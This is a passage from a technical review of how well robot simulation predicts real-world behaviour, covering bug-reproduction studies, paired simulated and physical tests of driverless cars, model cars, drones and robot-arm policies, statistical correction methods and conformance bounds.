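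The team judged another 21 bugs reproducible in theory. Eleven of these were general programming errors (ten were memory leaks), which the team considered outside the scope of the study. The other ten involved a function that no longer existed, a sensor that the simulator lacked, or unrealistic settings. The team judged only one bug impossible to reproduce. It involved mechanical vibration as the robot turned on the spot.

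The study also found that a test oracle needs to check for more than collisions, the only failures the team's original oracle detected. Some bugs made the robot drive in circles until time ran out, or report that it was blocked after it had reached its destination. Such a failure can occur in simulation and the test can still pass if nobody has written a property that forbids it.

Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample of 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot, autopilot software installed in more than a million vehicles. They found that most of the bugs occur under simple conditions that a simulator can easily recreate, although they had expected most to be impractical to reproduce in simulation. Ten appear only on particular physical hardware. The sample favours simulation somewhat, since it excludes the submarine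 software, for which no simulator existed. It also excludes changes that the team classed as improvements, which could include adjustments made because a vehicle handled badly in the field.

Both studies worked backwards from known bugs, which is much easier than finding unknown ones. Researchers can learn from the description of a fix which conditions trigger the bug and what to look for, and they can add missing physics to the simulator if necessary, as the Mana team did with inertia. Engineers looking for unknown bugs have to guess all of this. Timperley and colleagues mention the ExoMars lander, which crashed in 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators recreated the circumstances in simulation, the simulated lander crashed too.

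A study of Oz, a robot that weeds vegetable fields, provides better evidence because it compared simulated tests with the manufacturer's field tests. In *The virtual lands of Oz*, Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues ran the robot's software on weeding missions in randomly generated virtual fields. Although the simulator's physics was crude, these tests revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one that caused most of the failures. They also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed and the manufacturer confirmed, according to *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where the team worked. But some simulated failures would not have occurred on the real robot, so engineers have to check a failure before they redesign anything.

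These results concern software errors and don't carry over to failures caused by physics. A planner that deletes the wrong fact will do so both in simulation and on a physical robot, but a simulator without slippery areas cannot show a robot sliding into a crate.

### What developers say about simulation

Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, surveyed 82 robotics developers in November 2019. About 85% had used simulation for testing, but 28 of the 82 had at some point decided against using it for a project. Of these 28, who could give more than one reason, 15 said the simulator was not realistic or accurate enough and 15 said they lacked time or resources.

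One developer's simulator did not model the tyres, so the simulated vehicle cornered and braked unrealistically at higher speeds. Another developer struggled to combine simulations of radio signals and terrain. Developers also had problems unrelated to realism. Simulating several cameras at full resolution was too slow to be practical, documentation was poor, and some developers could not repeat a run exactly, which makes faults hard to track down.

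Few of these developers rejected simulation altogether. One wrote that "not everything can be tested, but a lot can be", which fits the bug studies well. The team recruited participants through online forums and mailing lists, and everyone who completed the survey had used a simulator, so the results are weak evidence about developers who avoid simulation entirely. Simulators have become faster and their images more realistic since 2019, but Aljalbout and colleagues still list contact, deformation and sensor effects among the unsolved problems.

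### Simulated numbers inside a proof

A simulator's errors can also enter a proof. Probabilistic model checkers need numbers, such as how long an action takes or how often a part fails, and engineers without measurements sometimes take these numbers from simulations.

*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a small aircraft with four rotors that searches a laboratory for objects, picks them up and carries them to a drop site. Explicit rules determine when it searches, grips, recharges or lands. The team wrote a detailed simulator of the aircraft and a much simpler model for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker used in the TaxiNet study.

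They simulated short pieces of the mission and used the results to fill in the PRISM model. While searching, for example, the modelled aircraft crosses one square of a grid per second, and its actuators fail with probability 0.00018 in each second. Gripping an object took 0.01 seconds in simulation, so the PRISM model allows it to take either zero seconds or one. Because the model leaves such choices open, PRISM calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each result. The team compared these ranges with 2,000 runs of the detailed simulator, using two objects:

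| Result | Range from PRISM | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Mission succeeds | 66.1% to 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Actuator fault | 1.8% to 4.1% | 3.35% |
| Average mission time | 101.3 to 223.7 s | 137.2 s |

All three simulated results lie within PRISM's ranges. In one place the paper instead gives the success rate as almost 80%, which is also within the range. The agreement suggests that the simple model represents the detailed simulator reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about a real aircraft because the two models share their assumptions.

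Comparing the PRISM model with the detailed simulator could not reveal a wrong actuator failure rate, because both would contain the same error. The team set the rate at 1% per minute in the simulator, and the PRISM model uses nearly the same rate. If real actuators failed twice as often, PRISM's range for the probability of a fault should have been roughly 3.6% to 8%.

Ireland and colleagues list several other simplifications, none of which PRISM's ranges account for. Picking up an object does not change how the simulated aircraft flies, although a 0.4-kilogram object adds about a quarter to the weight of a 1.5-kilogram aircraft. The simulation has no air disturbances, the software detects every fault immediately, and the gripper never blocks the camera's view.

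The detailed simulator was still useful. Early runs produced situations that the aircraft's rules did not cover, so the designers added more rules, including one for finding an object again after losing sight of it.

### Domain randomisation and system identification

Roboticists who train controllers in simulation deal with the reality gap mainly by making the controller tolerate it or by making the simulator more accurate.

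Domain randomisation takes the first approach. Developers train a controller, usually a neural network, in many simulations in which mass, friction, delays, sensor noise and lighting vary at random within chosen ranges. The controller has to work across all these variations, so it may also handle the real robot as one more variation. In a project that used a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, the training program widened the ranges as the controller improved.

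In system identification, engineers record how the real robot responds to commands and adjust the simulator until it produces similar motion. They can adjust delays and control rates as well as physical quantities such as friction. Changing these values can't fix equations that are wrong, such as ones that treat a flexible part as rigid, so some teams train a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions.

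According to a review by Aljalbout and colleagues, by 2025 controllers trained in simulation had enabled four-legged robots to cross difficult terrain, robot hands to handle objects skilfully, and drones to beat human champions in races. They add that transfer from simulation to a real robot can fail, and that failures can endanger people nearby.

Domain randomisation gives no guarantee because the controller trains on a finite sample of simulated robots. If the training range for braking runs from 1.6 to 2.4 metres per second squared, a floor that allows only 1.5 lies outside it. Even within the range, training rewards good average performance, so a controller that occasionally fails can still score well. Randomisation also can't vary slippery patches if the simulator doesn't model them. Very wide ranges may make the controller too cautious or prevent it from learning the task. In the Khepera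 experiments, doubling the measured noise gave worse results on the real robot than using the measured level.

System identification has a different weakness, because several sets of values can fit the same recordings. For example, a 100-kilogram robot with 200 newtons of braking force would brake at 2 metres per second squared, and so would a 200-kilogram robot with 400 newtons. With a 50-kilogram crate on board, the lighter robot would brake at only 1.33 metres per second squared and the heavier one at 1.6. Weighing the robot would show which values are right, but many quantities are harder to measure separately. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a block that is hard to push across a table because of its mass, its friction or both. Engineers can combine the two methods by estimating which values fit the recordings and then randomising over them.

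Both methods mainly aim to reduce what Aljalbout and colleagues call the performance gap, the difference between a controller's average score in simulation and on the real robot:

performance gap = |average score in simulation − average score on the robot|

A small gap between simulated and real performance doesn't show that a robot is safe. If a robot delivers 97% of its crates both in simulation and in the warehouse, the gap is zero, but the simulated failures might all be dropped crates while the real ones are collisions with people.

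The most accurate simulator may not produce the best controller. Aljalbout and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to be accurate mainly in high-scoring situations led to better control than models trained to be equally accurate everywhere. Models trained this way are poorly suited to verification, because whether a safety property holds depends on what happens in the situations that a good controller normally avoids.

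## The same tests run in simulation and on physical machines

A paired test is one test case that engineers run both in simulation and on the physical machine. Paired tests can show how often simulated results hold for the real robot, which simulated runs alone can't. They are slow and expensive, so most studies include only a few. Researchers often choose the cases deliberately rather than at random, which limits the conclusions the results can support.

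### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran paired tests of a full-sized driverless car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses neural networks to find obstacles in laser scanner data, then predicts how the obstacles will move and plans the car's path.

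The team first built a digital copy of part of the site. They drove around it collecting laser scans and photographs, turned the scans into a three-dimensional surface that included bumps and cracks in the road, and covered the surface with the photographs. Apollo could then drive a simulated car through the copy.

In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. The pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, and three parameters can vary:

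- the delay before the pedestrian starts to cross, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance walked before hesitating, from 4 to 7 metres
- the length of the hesitation, from 1 to 3 seconds

The safety property, □ (distance > 2.5 m), required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to always be more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian in front of the car at this limit is almost touching it. The car's sides are only 0.95 metres from its centre, so the property can be violated without a near-collision when the pedestrian is beside the car.

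A falsification program simulated 1,294 cases, of which about 2% violated the property. The team chose seven cases for the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning safe but with parameters close to those of unsafe cases. The last two had only safe cases around them. The team left out a second group of unsafe cases, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

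On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The equipment could not start by itself after a set delay, so a person started it when a timer ran out. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for the runs.

| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
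| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

In the first run of the first unsafe case, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it.

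### What 23 runs can support

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the unsafe simulated cases were unsafe on the track and 93.3% of the safe ones were safe. These are percentages of runs, not of cases, and the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| Result in simulation | Track runs with the same result | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 24% to 91% |
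| Safe | 14 of 15 | 93.3% | 68% to 99.8% |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat all runs as independent. The eight runs in the first row are repeats of only two cases.

The runs do support the weaker claim that the cases which failed in simulation were more dangerous on the track than the others. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, again assuming independent runs. This is useful to a team choosing which tests to run on the track.

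For a team deciding whether the car is safe, the second row matters more, because about 98% of the simulated cases were safe. If the team ran all 1,294 cases once on the track, then at the measured rates the 26 or so that failed in simulation would produce about 16 unsafe runs and the other 1,268 would produce about 85. Most of the unsafe runs would therefore come from cases that were safe in simulation, although the confidence interval for those cases ranges from 2 to about 400 unsafe runs. The measured rate is probably too high for safe cases in general, because the team chose three of the five for being close to failures.

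The only unsafe run among these cases was in Marginal 3, where the car passed within 1.94 metres of the dummy's centre. The robustness margin did not indicate this risk, because the smallest distance in simulation was 5.85 metres, more than in Safe 1. However, Marginal 3 was near failed cases in the parameter space, which was a sign of risk. One run is limited evidence, but it suggests choosing track tests by the results of nearby cases as well as by their own margins.

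Repeated track runs of the same case also gave very different results. In Marginal 2, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from starting the dummy by hand. To remove that cause, the team simulated four of the track runs five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. They measured the difference between two of the car's paths by the worst mismatch at any point, counting a metre and a second equally. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on this scale. Repeated simulations of the same case differed by 1 to 4. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly account for a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not accurate enough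 to give guarantees about the real car.

### Why the real car failed

The team replayed the track recordings and identified a probable cause for each unsafe run:

| Probable cause | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 | Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car hit the dummy |
| Prediction | 1 | Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car |
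| Planning | 4 | Apollo alternated between giving way and going first |

The warehouse robot's proof lacked the premise that the robot's beliefs include every real obstacle. That premise was false in only one of these six runs, so better vision alone would probably not have prevented what went wrong in the other five.

The same case could also fail for different reasons, as when the first unsafe case led to a perception failure in one run and a planning failure in the next. A simulated failure that recurs on the track may therefore have a different cause there, so fixing the simulated fault may not fix the real one. Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how often current driverless cars would fail this test.

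### Matching steering and different paths

With small vehicles, researchers can run many more paired tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale model car, on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They built a digital copy of the room and track, and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real camera.

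They tested three neural-network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which each turn camera images directly into a steering angle. The team trained two versions of each design, one on 30 laps driven by a person in the simulator and one on 30 laps driven on the real track. All six networks then completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

Over those laps, the steering angles of the simulated and physical cars showed no statistically significant difference. The cars' positions across the track did differ significantly for all three designs, but the difference was large only for Chauffeur and negligible for Epoch. The physical car made sharper turns and more frequent corrections.

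How can the steering match and the path differ? The comparison of steering pools all the angles from 50 laps and ignores their order. Suppose that each command turns a car one degree to the left or right, and that the car then rolls forward a little before the next command:

| Commands | Heading after each command | Where the car ends |
|---|---|---|
| left, left, right, right | 1°, 2°, 1°, 0° left | Left of its original line |
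| left, right, right, left | 1° left, 0°, 1° right, 0° | On its original line |

Each car received two left and two right commands, so their steering angles have the same distribution, but only the second car returns to its line.

Delays have a similar effect, because the physical car's steering takes time to respond to the network, while the simulated car's responds at once. At the top speed of 1.4 metres per second, the car would travel 14 centimetres, more than a quarter of the track's width, before a correction delayed by 0.1 seconds took effect. The camera would then see a different part of the track, and the network would have to correct for a larger error. Comparing single predictions leaves out this feedback, which exists only in the closed loop. Stocco and colleagues note that from the steering data alone they would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour carried over well.

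Two features of the study weaken its evidence about simulators. Each design used separate networks in simulation and on the physical car, so some of the difference may come from the training laps. The physical car also could not measure its position across the track, so another neural network estimated it from the camera images. That network's average error was 2.3 centimetres in a check with the car stationary.

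### Corrupted and adversarial images

Stocco and colleagues then altered the camera images while the cars drove. One kind of alteration was ordinary corruption, such as blur, fog, noise or a change in brightness, at five levels of severity. The other was an adversarial pattern, a faint image computed to push the network's steering in one direction. The software added it to the camera images either for the whole lap or only near a curve. With three designs, this gave 321 configurations, and one lap of each in both environments made 642 tests. Adding up the results for the three designs gives:

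| Result | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, car left the track | 197 of 285 (69%) | 206 of 285 (72%) |
| Corrupted images, car left and could not return | 152 of 285 (53%) | 191 of 285 (67%) |
| Adversarial images, car left the track | 32 of 36 (89%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

Corrupted images caused only slightly more failures on the physical car than in simulation, but the failures were more serious. Epoch failed less often on the physical track (72 times) than in simulation (77 times). With adversarial images, ten failures occurred in simulation but not on the physical car. Eight of these were Chauffeur's, which failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and in no physical ones. DAVE-2 failed in every lap in both environments. Stocco and colleagues think real images are too noisy and variable for a fixed pattern to work as reliably as it does on clean simulated ones.

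They suggest that developers can therefore test adversarial images only in simulation. The results support this, since no configuration did worse on the physical car, but 36 configurations on one track are weak evidence for skipping physical tests of deliberate attacks. An attacker could also use real images to compute a pattern that accounts for the noise.

Of 86 configurations that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car. To identify these in advance, the team had the network predict the steering angle many times for the same image during each simulated lap, with random units switched off, and used the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Repeating only the configurations with above-median uncertainty on the physical car would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports the four missed failures as 5%, which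 is their share of all 86 configurations. They make up 16% of the failures, and in all four the car left the track and could not return.

Each configuration ran only one lap in each environment. Since repeated runs of the same case differed so much on the GoMentum track, some of the disagreements here may be due to chance.

### From a recorded flight to simulated tests

Engineers can also start with the physical run and build a simulated one to match it. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) does this for a drone that had flown autonomously across a car park containing a large cargo container. A search program adjusted the size, position and angle of an obstacle in the simulator until the simulated drone followed nearly the same path as the real one.

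The program ran ten times from each of two starting guesses. It reduced the distance between the two paths from 6.87 metres to an average of 1.14 metres with the first guess, and from 2.25 metres to an average of 1.05 metres with the second. By a different measure, the remaining mismatch was almost as small as the difference between repeated simulated flights.

This shows that the simulator can reproduce one flight, but not that it can predict the next one. The ten searches found different obstacles that led to similar paths. If the simulated drone turned too late, the program could compensate by moving the obstacle, which would hide the error. System identification has the same weakness. A stronger test would be to move the real container, predict the drone's new path in simulation, and then fly the real drone.

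MazraehKhatiri also used the program to make tests harder. The program started from a simulated flight that safely passed a large building, then added a second obstacle and moved it to bring the drone closer to a collision. In the resulting tests, the drone hesitated between routes, crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. These runs reveal a weakness in the navigation software that developers should examine, but because they were all simulated, the percentages are not crash rates for a real drone.

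### Controllers that passed a statistical check

Some teams require a statistical guarantee in simulation before running a system on hardware. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained neural networks for a cart-pole (a cart that slides along a rail and keeps a pole balanced upright) and a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors).

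Their program trains a controller for a limited region of starting states, such as small displacements of the cart. It then simulates runs with randomly chosen starting states and disturbances. If a run violates the safety limits or scores below the required minimum, the program adds that case to the training set and trains again. If enough runs finish without a failure, the controller passes, and the program tries a larger region. Passing gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of such simulated runs would fail. A simple version of this check needs 459 random runs in a row without a failure.

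The final regions for the cart-pole and quadrotor were 6 and 224 times as large as those in which a conventional linear controller was mathematically proven safe. Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, failed the check. Their estimated violation rates in simulation ranged from about 3% to 54%, depending on the machine and region.

The team ran only the controllers that had passed, plus the linear controller, on the physical machines. With the network trained with random sensor and motor errors, the cart-pole settled within 1.7 seconds from every starting position, whether or not a powerful fan was blowing at it. With the linear controller, it usually took almost the full 20 seconds of the run. On the quadrotor, the same training method gave the smallest tracking errors, while the linear controller failed when the team switched on the fan.

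The linear controller failed on the real aircraft even though its proof was sound. The proof covered an approximate model of the aircraft without the fan, so the real aircraft could behave in ways the model excluded.

The experiments give much less evidence that the statistical check predicts safety on hardware. Curcio and colleagues did not fly the controllers that failed the check, so nobody knows whether those would have done worse. They report scores, settling times and tracking errors, but not how often safety violations occurred. They would need 459 flights without a violation to confirm the 1% limit on a real quadrotor with the same confidence, and the starting conditions and disturbances would have to be drawn at random as in the simulator.

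Passing the check also did not ensure that a controller would work in later tests. An early cart-pole controller passed for its smaller region but could not stabilise the pole in the deployment tests. Early quadrotor controllers passed in one simulator but failed to complete a course in a more detailed one. Curcio and colleagues take this as evidence that controllers need a large verified region before deployment. A simpler explanation for part of this is that the course took the aircraft into conditions the check had not covered.

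### Robot policies with no symbolic layer

Many recent robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs movements. This kind of learned controller, usually called a policy, doesn't produce a list of facts or a plan that a checker could examine, so most of the evidence about it comes from tests.

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, compared simulated and physical tests of policies on the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Typical instructions were to put every object in a bin, or to place the tongs between the razor and the toy fire truck. Four of the systems were vision-language-action models. In the fifth, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to find and place objects and handed the grasping to one of the four, Galaxea 0.5. All the learned policies had trained on this set-up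 only in simulation, and each system ran with the same parameters on 45 matched arrangements of objects:

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The five systems rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. However, some neighbours in the ranking are very close in the real runs. π0.5 succeeded in 8 and MolmoAct2 in 7, so two changed outcomes would have reversed their order. The first system's lead over Galaxea 0.5, 29 real successes to 24, could also be due to chance.

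The simulated success rates were too high for every system. Hickok traces much of the gap on the bin tasks to the bin's mass. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones.

The real arm failed in 57 of the 126 runs that had succeeded in simulation, and succeeded in only 10 of the 99 that had failed in simulation. Simulated failures therefore predicted the real result much better than simulated successes did. The track study found the reverse, with safe results carrying over more often than unsafe ones. One reason for the difference is that the real arm failed in 65% of runs, while only 26% of runs on the track were unsafe. A simulated result that matches the more common real outcome will usually look more reliable, so agreement percentages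 from one study do not carry over to a robot that fails more or less often.

Other evidence on rankings is mixed. *AutoEval* (2025) found that the differences between simulation and reality affected some policies more than others, which made the rankings inconsistent. Those experiments used SIMPLER, a simulator that copies real test scenes closely and had earlier ranked policies well. Hickok cites a later comparison, with 1,115 real runs of five policies, in which SIMPLER's ranking again agreed only weakly with the real one. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation with real results for a different kind of simulator, a neural network that generates video of what the robot would do. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) directly compared its simulator with a real robot on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, using three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both, which is little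 evidence of how well the simulator ranks policies of similar quality.

A good ranking in one benchmark seems to depend on that benchmark's simulator, set of policies and physical set-up. Developers can use the ranking to discard clearly weak policies, but close results need physical tests.

### Rankings, failure rates and safety properties

Suppose the warehouse robot's developers compare two navigation policies, A and B. In simulation, A hits a shelf in 1% of runs and B in 2%. In the warehouse, A hits a shelf in 10% of runs and B in 20%. The simulation correctly showed that A is better, but its collision rates were too low by a factor of ten. Neither policy satisfies the property "the robot never hits a shelf".

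A simulation can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another:

| Question | What has to carry over from simulation | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is better? | The order of the success rates | Two policies whose real order is reversed |
| How often will the robot fail? | The failure rate itself, within a stated error | A real rate outside that error |
| Will a certain event never happen? | The absence of the event, in every permitted situation | One real run in which it happens |

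Researchers often report two measures of agreement between simulated and real tests of robot policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. If three policies score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 60%, 50% and 40% on the real robot, the correlation is 1, although every simulated rate is 30 points too high. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation, measures only errors in how the simulator ranks the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate from any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across all the policies. Swapping two policies whose real success rates differ by 5 points therefore raises the value less than swapping two that differ by 40. Hickok found a value of zero for the SO-101, which means that the simulator ranked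 the policies in the right order.

Neither measure concerns the safety property. If a robot completes 45 simulated and 45 real runs without a collision, the observed collision rates agree exactly, but the true rate on the real robot could still be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence. Agreement on success can also hide differences in how a robot behaves. For example, an arm that drops a cup gently into a bin and one that flings it there both count as successes. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to compare videos of simulated runs, and reports differences in quality that success and failure labels do not capture.

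Hickok advises treating simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones. That held for the five systems in the study, but it may not hold for other systems. The Donkey Car, for example, did better against adversarial images on the real track than in simulation.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

If a simulator is wrong by a consistent amount, a few physical runs can measure the error and correct a much larger number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method for this called SureSim. It draws a large set of test situations at random, simulates all of them, and runs a small random selection on the real robot as well. In a simple version of the calculation:

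estimated real success rate = average of the additional simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a robot arm runs the same 40 tests in simulation and in reality, succeeding 32 times in simulation and 24 times in reality. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average difference is (24 − 32)/40, or −20 percentage points. If the arm succeeds in 80% of 1,000 additional simulated runs, its estimated real success rate is 80% minus 20 points, or 60%.

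The 40 physical runs alone would also have given 60%, since 24 of 40 succeeded. The advantage of the simulated runs is a smaller uncertainty, and it depends on whether simulation and reality agree on individual cases:

| Method | Pairs that succeeded only in simulation | Pairs that succeeded only in reality | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 physical runs alone | – | – | 60% | 7.7 |
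| Corrected simulation, 80% of pairs agree | 8 | 0 | 60% | 6.4 |
| Corrected simulation, 60% of pairs agree | 12 | 4 | 60% | 9.6 |

In the second row, the correction gives about as much precision as 58 physical runs would give alone. In the third, the simulator has the same average error, but individual simulated results predict the paired physical results so poorly that using the simulation makes the estimate worse.

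In experiments with two robot-arm policies, Badithela and colleagues report saving 20 to 25% of the physical trials. They also describe a case where the gap was too large for simulation to help, and they offer a more cautious version of their method that combines the corrected result with the result from physical runs alone. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to tasks that need fine manipulation.

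A reduction of a fifth or a quarter is modest, and it would not be possible with some policies. In the SO-101 study, the share of pairs with the same outcome ranged from 56% to 91% across policies. The simple correction would have reduced the uncertainty at 91% but increased it at 56%, even though the simulator ranked all five systems correctly.

The method's confidence intervals are valid no matter how poor the simulator is, but only if the test situations and the subset run physically are both chosen at random. The seven cases from the GoMentum track would not meet this condition, because the team picked them based on their simulated results. The intervals also apply only to the average over the situations that the team chose to sample. If those include no wet floors, the corrected success rate does not apply to wet floors, even with more runs.

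## Measured bounds on the difference between simulator and robot

SureSim corrects an average success rate, so it cannot show how close any single run came to a collision. Engineers can find this out by measuring how far the real robot strays from its simulated path and subtracting that distance from the simulated clearance. If any clearance is left, the real robot did not touch the obstacle.

### From simulated clearance to real clearance

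Suppose the warehouse robot drives past a shelf in simulation and then takes the same route in the real warehouse. Let s(t) and r(t) be the positions of the simulated and real robots t seconds after the start, and suppose they are never more than a distance e apart:

‖r(t) − s(t)‖ ≤ e at every time t

The clearance c(p) is the distance from a position p to the nearest point of the shelf. Take the point of the shelf nearest to the real robot. The simulated robot could reach it by first moving to the real robot's position, at most e away, and then covering the real robot's clearance. The simulated clearance cannot be longer than this detour:

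c(s(t)) ≤ e + c(r(t)), so c(r(t)) ≥ c(s(t)) − e

This holds at every moment, so the smallest real clearance is at least the smallest simulated clearance minus e. If the simulated robot always stays at least 0.40 metres from the shelf and e is 0.15 metres, the real robot stays at least 0.25 metres away.

The same figures are not enough to show whether the real robot obeyed a stricter rule, such as "always stay at least 0.30 metres from the shelf". The simulated run satisfies that rule with a robustness margin of only 0.10 metres, which is less than e, so the real robot could have broken it.

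For a long robot, e has to cover the corners as well as the centre. A corner half a metre from the centre moves almost 9 centimetres if the heading is wrong by 10 degrees. Moving obstacles add more error. If a real worker walks up to 0.30 metres away from the simulated worker's path, the clearance can shrink by 0.45 metres in total, which is more than the spare clearance in the simulated run.

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this argument for any margin that changes by at most a known amount when the trajectory changes. Like clearance, the usual robustness margin of a temporal-logic property never changes by more than the largest distance between the two trajectories. Other quantities, such as braking distance, can change by more. If the brakes slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared, a speed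 error of 0.1 metres per second changes the braking distance by about 0.1 metres at 2 metres per second and about 0.2 metres at 4 metres per second.

The general version also allows for runs that break the limits. Suppose 99% of simulated runs keep a clearance of 0.40 metres, and 95% of real runs stay within 0.15 metres of their simulated counterparts. Even if the two kinds of exception never coincide, they affect only 6% of runs, so at least 94% of real runs keep a clearance of 0.25 metres. A statistical check in simulation, like the one Curcio and colleagues used, could supply the 99% figure, but the 95% figure has to come from tests on hardware.

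### How many hardware runs e requires

Each paired test measures the largest distance between the real and simulated robots during the run. Suppose engineers run 59 paired tests, drawing the routes, loads and starting positions at random from those the robot will meet in use, and the distance never exceeds 0.15 metres.

If fewer than 95% of all such runs stayed within 0.15 metres, each test would have had less than a 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all 59 did would then be below:

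0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

This is less than 5%, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will stay within 0.15 metres. If the simulated clearance is at least 0.40 metres on every route, at least 95% of real runs will then keep 0.25 metres or more. Higher shares need many more runs:

| Share of future runs within e | Runs needed for 95% confidence, all within e |
|---|---|
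| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The numbers in the table are the same whether the engineers fix e before the tests or set it to the largest difference they measure. But they cannot discard a run afterwards because its difference is too large. To allow one run outside e, they need 93 runs instead of 59.

Conformal prediction, the method Qin and colleagues use, needs fewer runs but gives a weaker guarantee. If 19 past runs and the next one are all drawn in the same way, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest difference. If e is set to the largest of the 19 past differences, it therefore covers the next run with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. An unlucky set can give an e that is too small, and the confidence that e covers at least 95% of future runs is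 only 62%.

Neither method limits how far the other 5% of runs may stray, and those runs may all occur in one place. For example, if one route in 20 crosses a patch of oil on which the robot always slides, the robot can exceed e every time it takes that route and the 95% figure can still be true.

Qin and colleagues offer a stricter version that covers the worst case among the permitted inputs. They tried it on a simulated vehicle, dividing its possible starting positions into 25 cells, collecting 650 runs in each, and adding an allowance for positions between the tested ones. The bound was 0.82, compared with about 0.67 for the ordinary method at a similar level. Calculating it took more than 16,000 runs, and few teams could collect that many on hardware.

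A valid bound can also be too large to be useful. The same study compared two controllers for the simulated vehicle, with the first standing in for the simulator and the second for the robot. In about 95% of runs, the first controller satisfied the property with a margin of at least 0.30, and the two vehicles stayed within 0.71 of each other. Subtracting 0.71 from 0.30 gives −0.41, so the bound cannot show that the second controller satisfies the property. Yet it did, with a margin of at least 0.11 in about 95% of its runs. All the study's examples, including an F-16 aircraft and a spacecraft, were simulated.

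### Staying close and staying inside

Under one definition of conformance, a model conforms to a robot if their trajectories never, or rarely, differ by more than the distance e. Reachset conformance instead requires the model's possible outputs at each time step to include the robot's.

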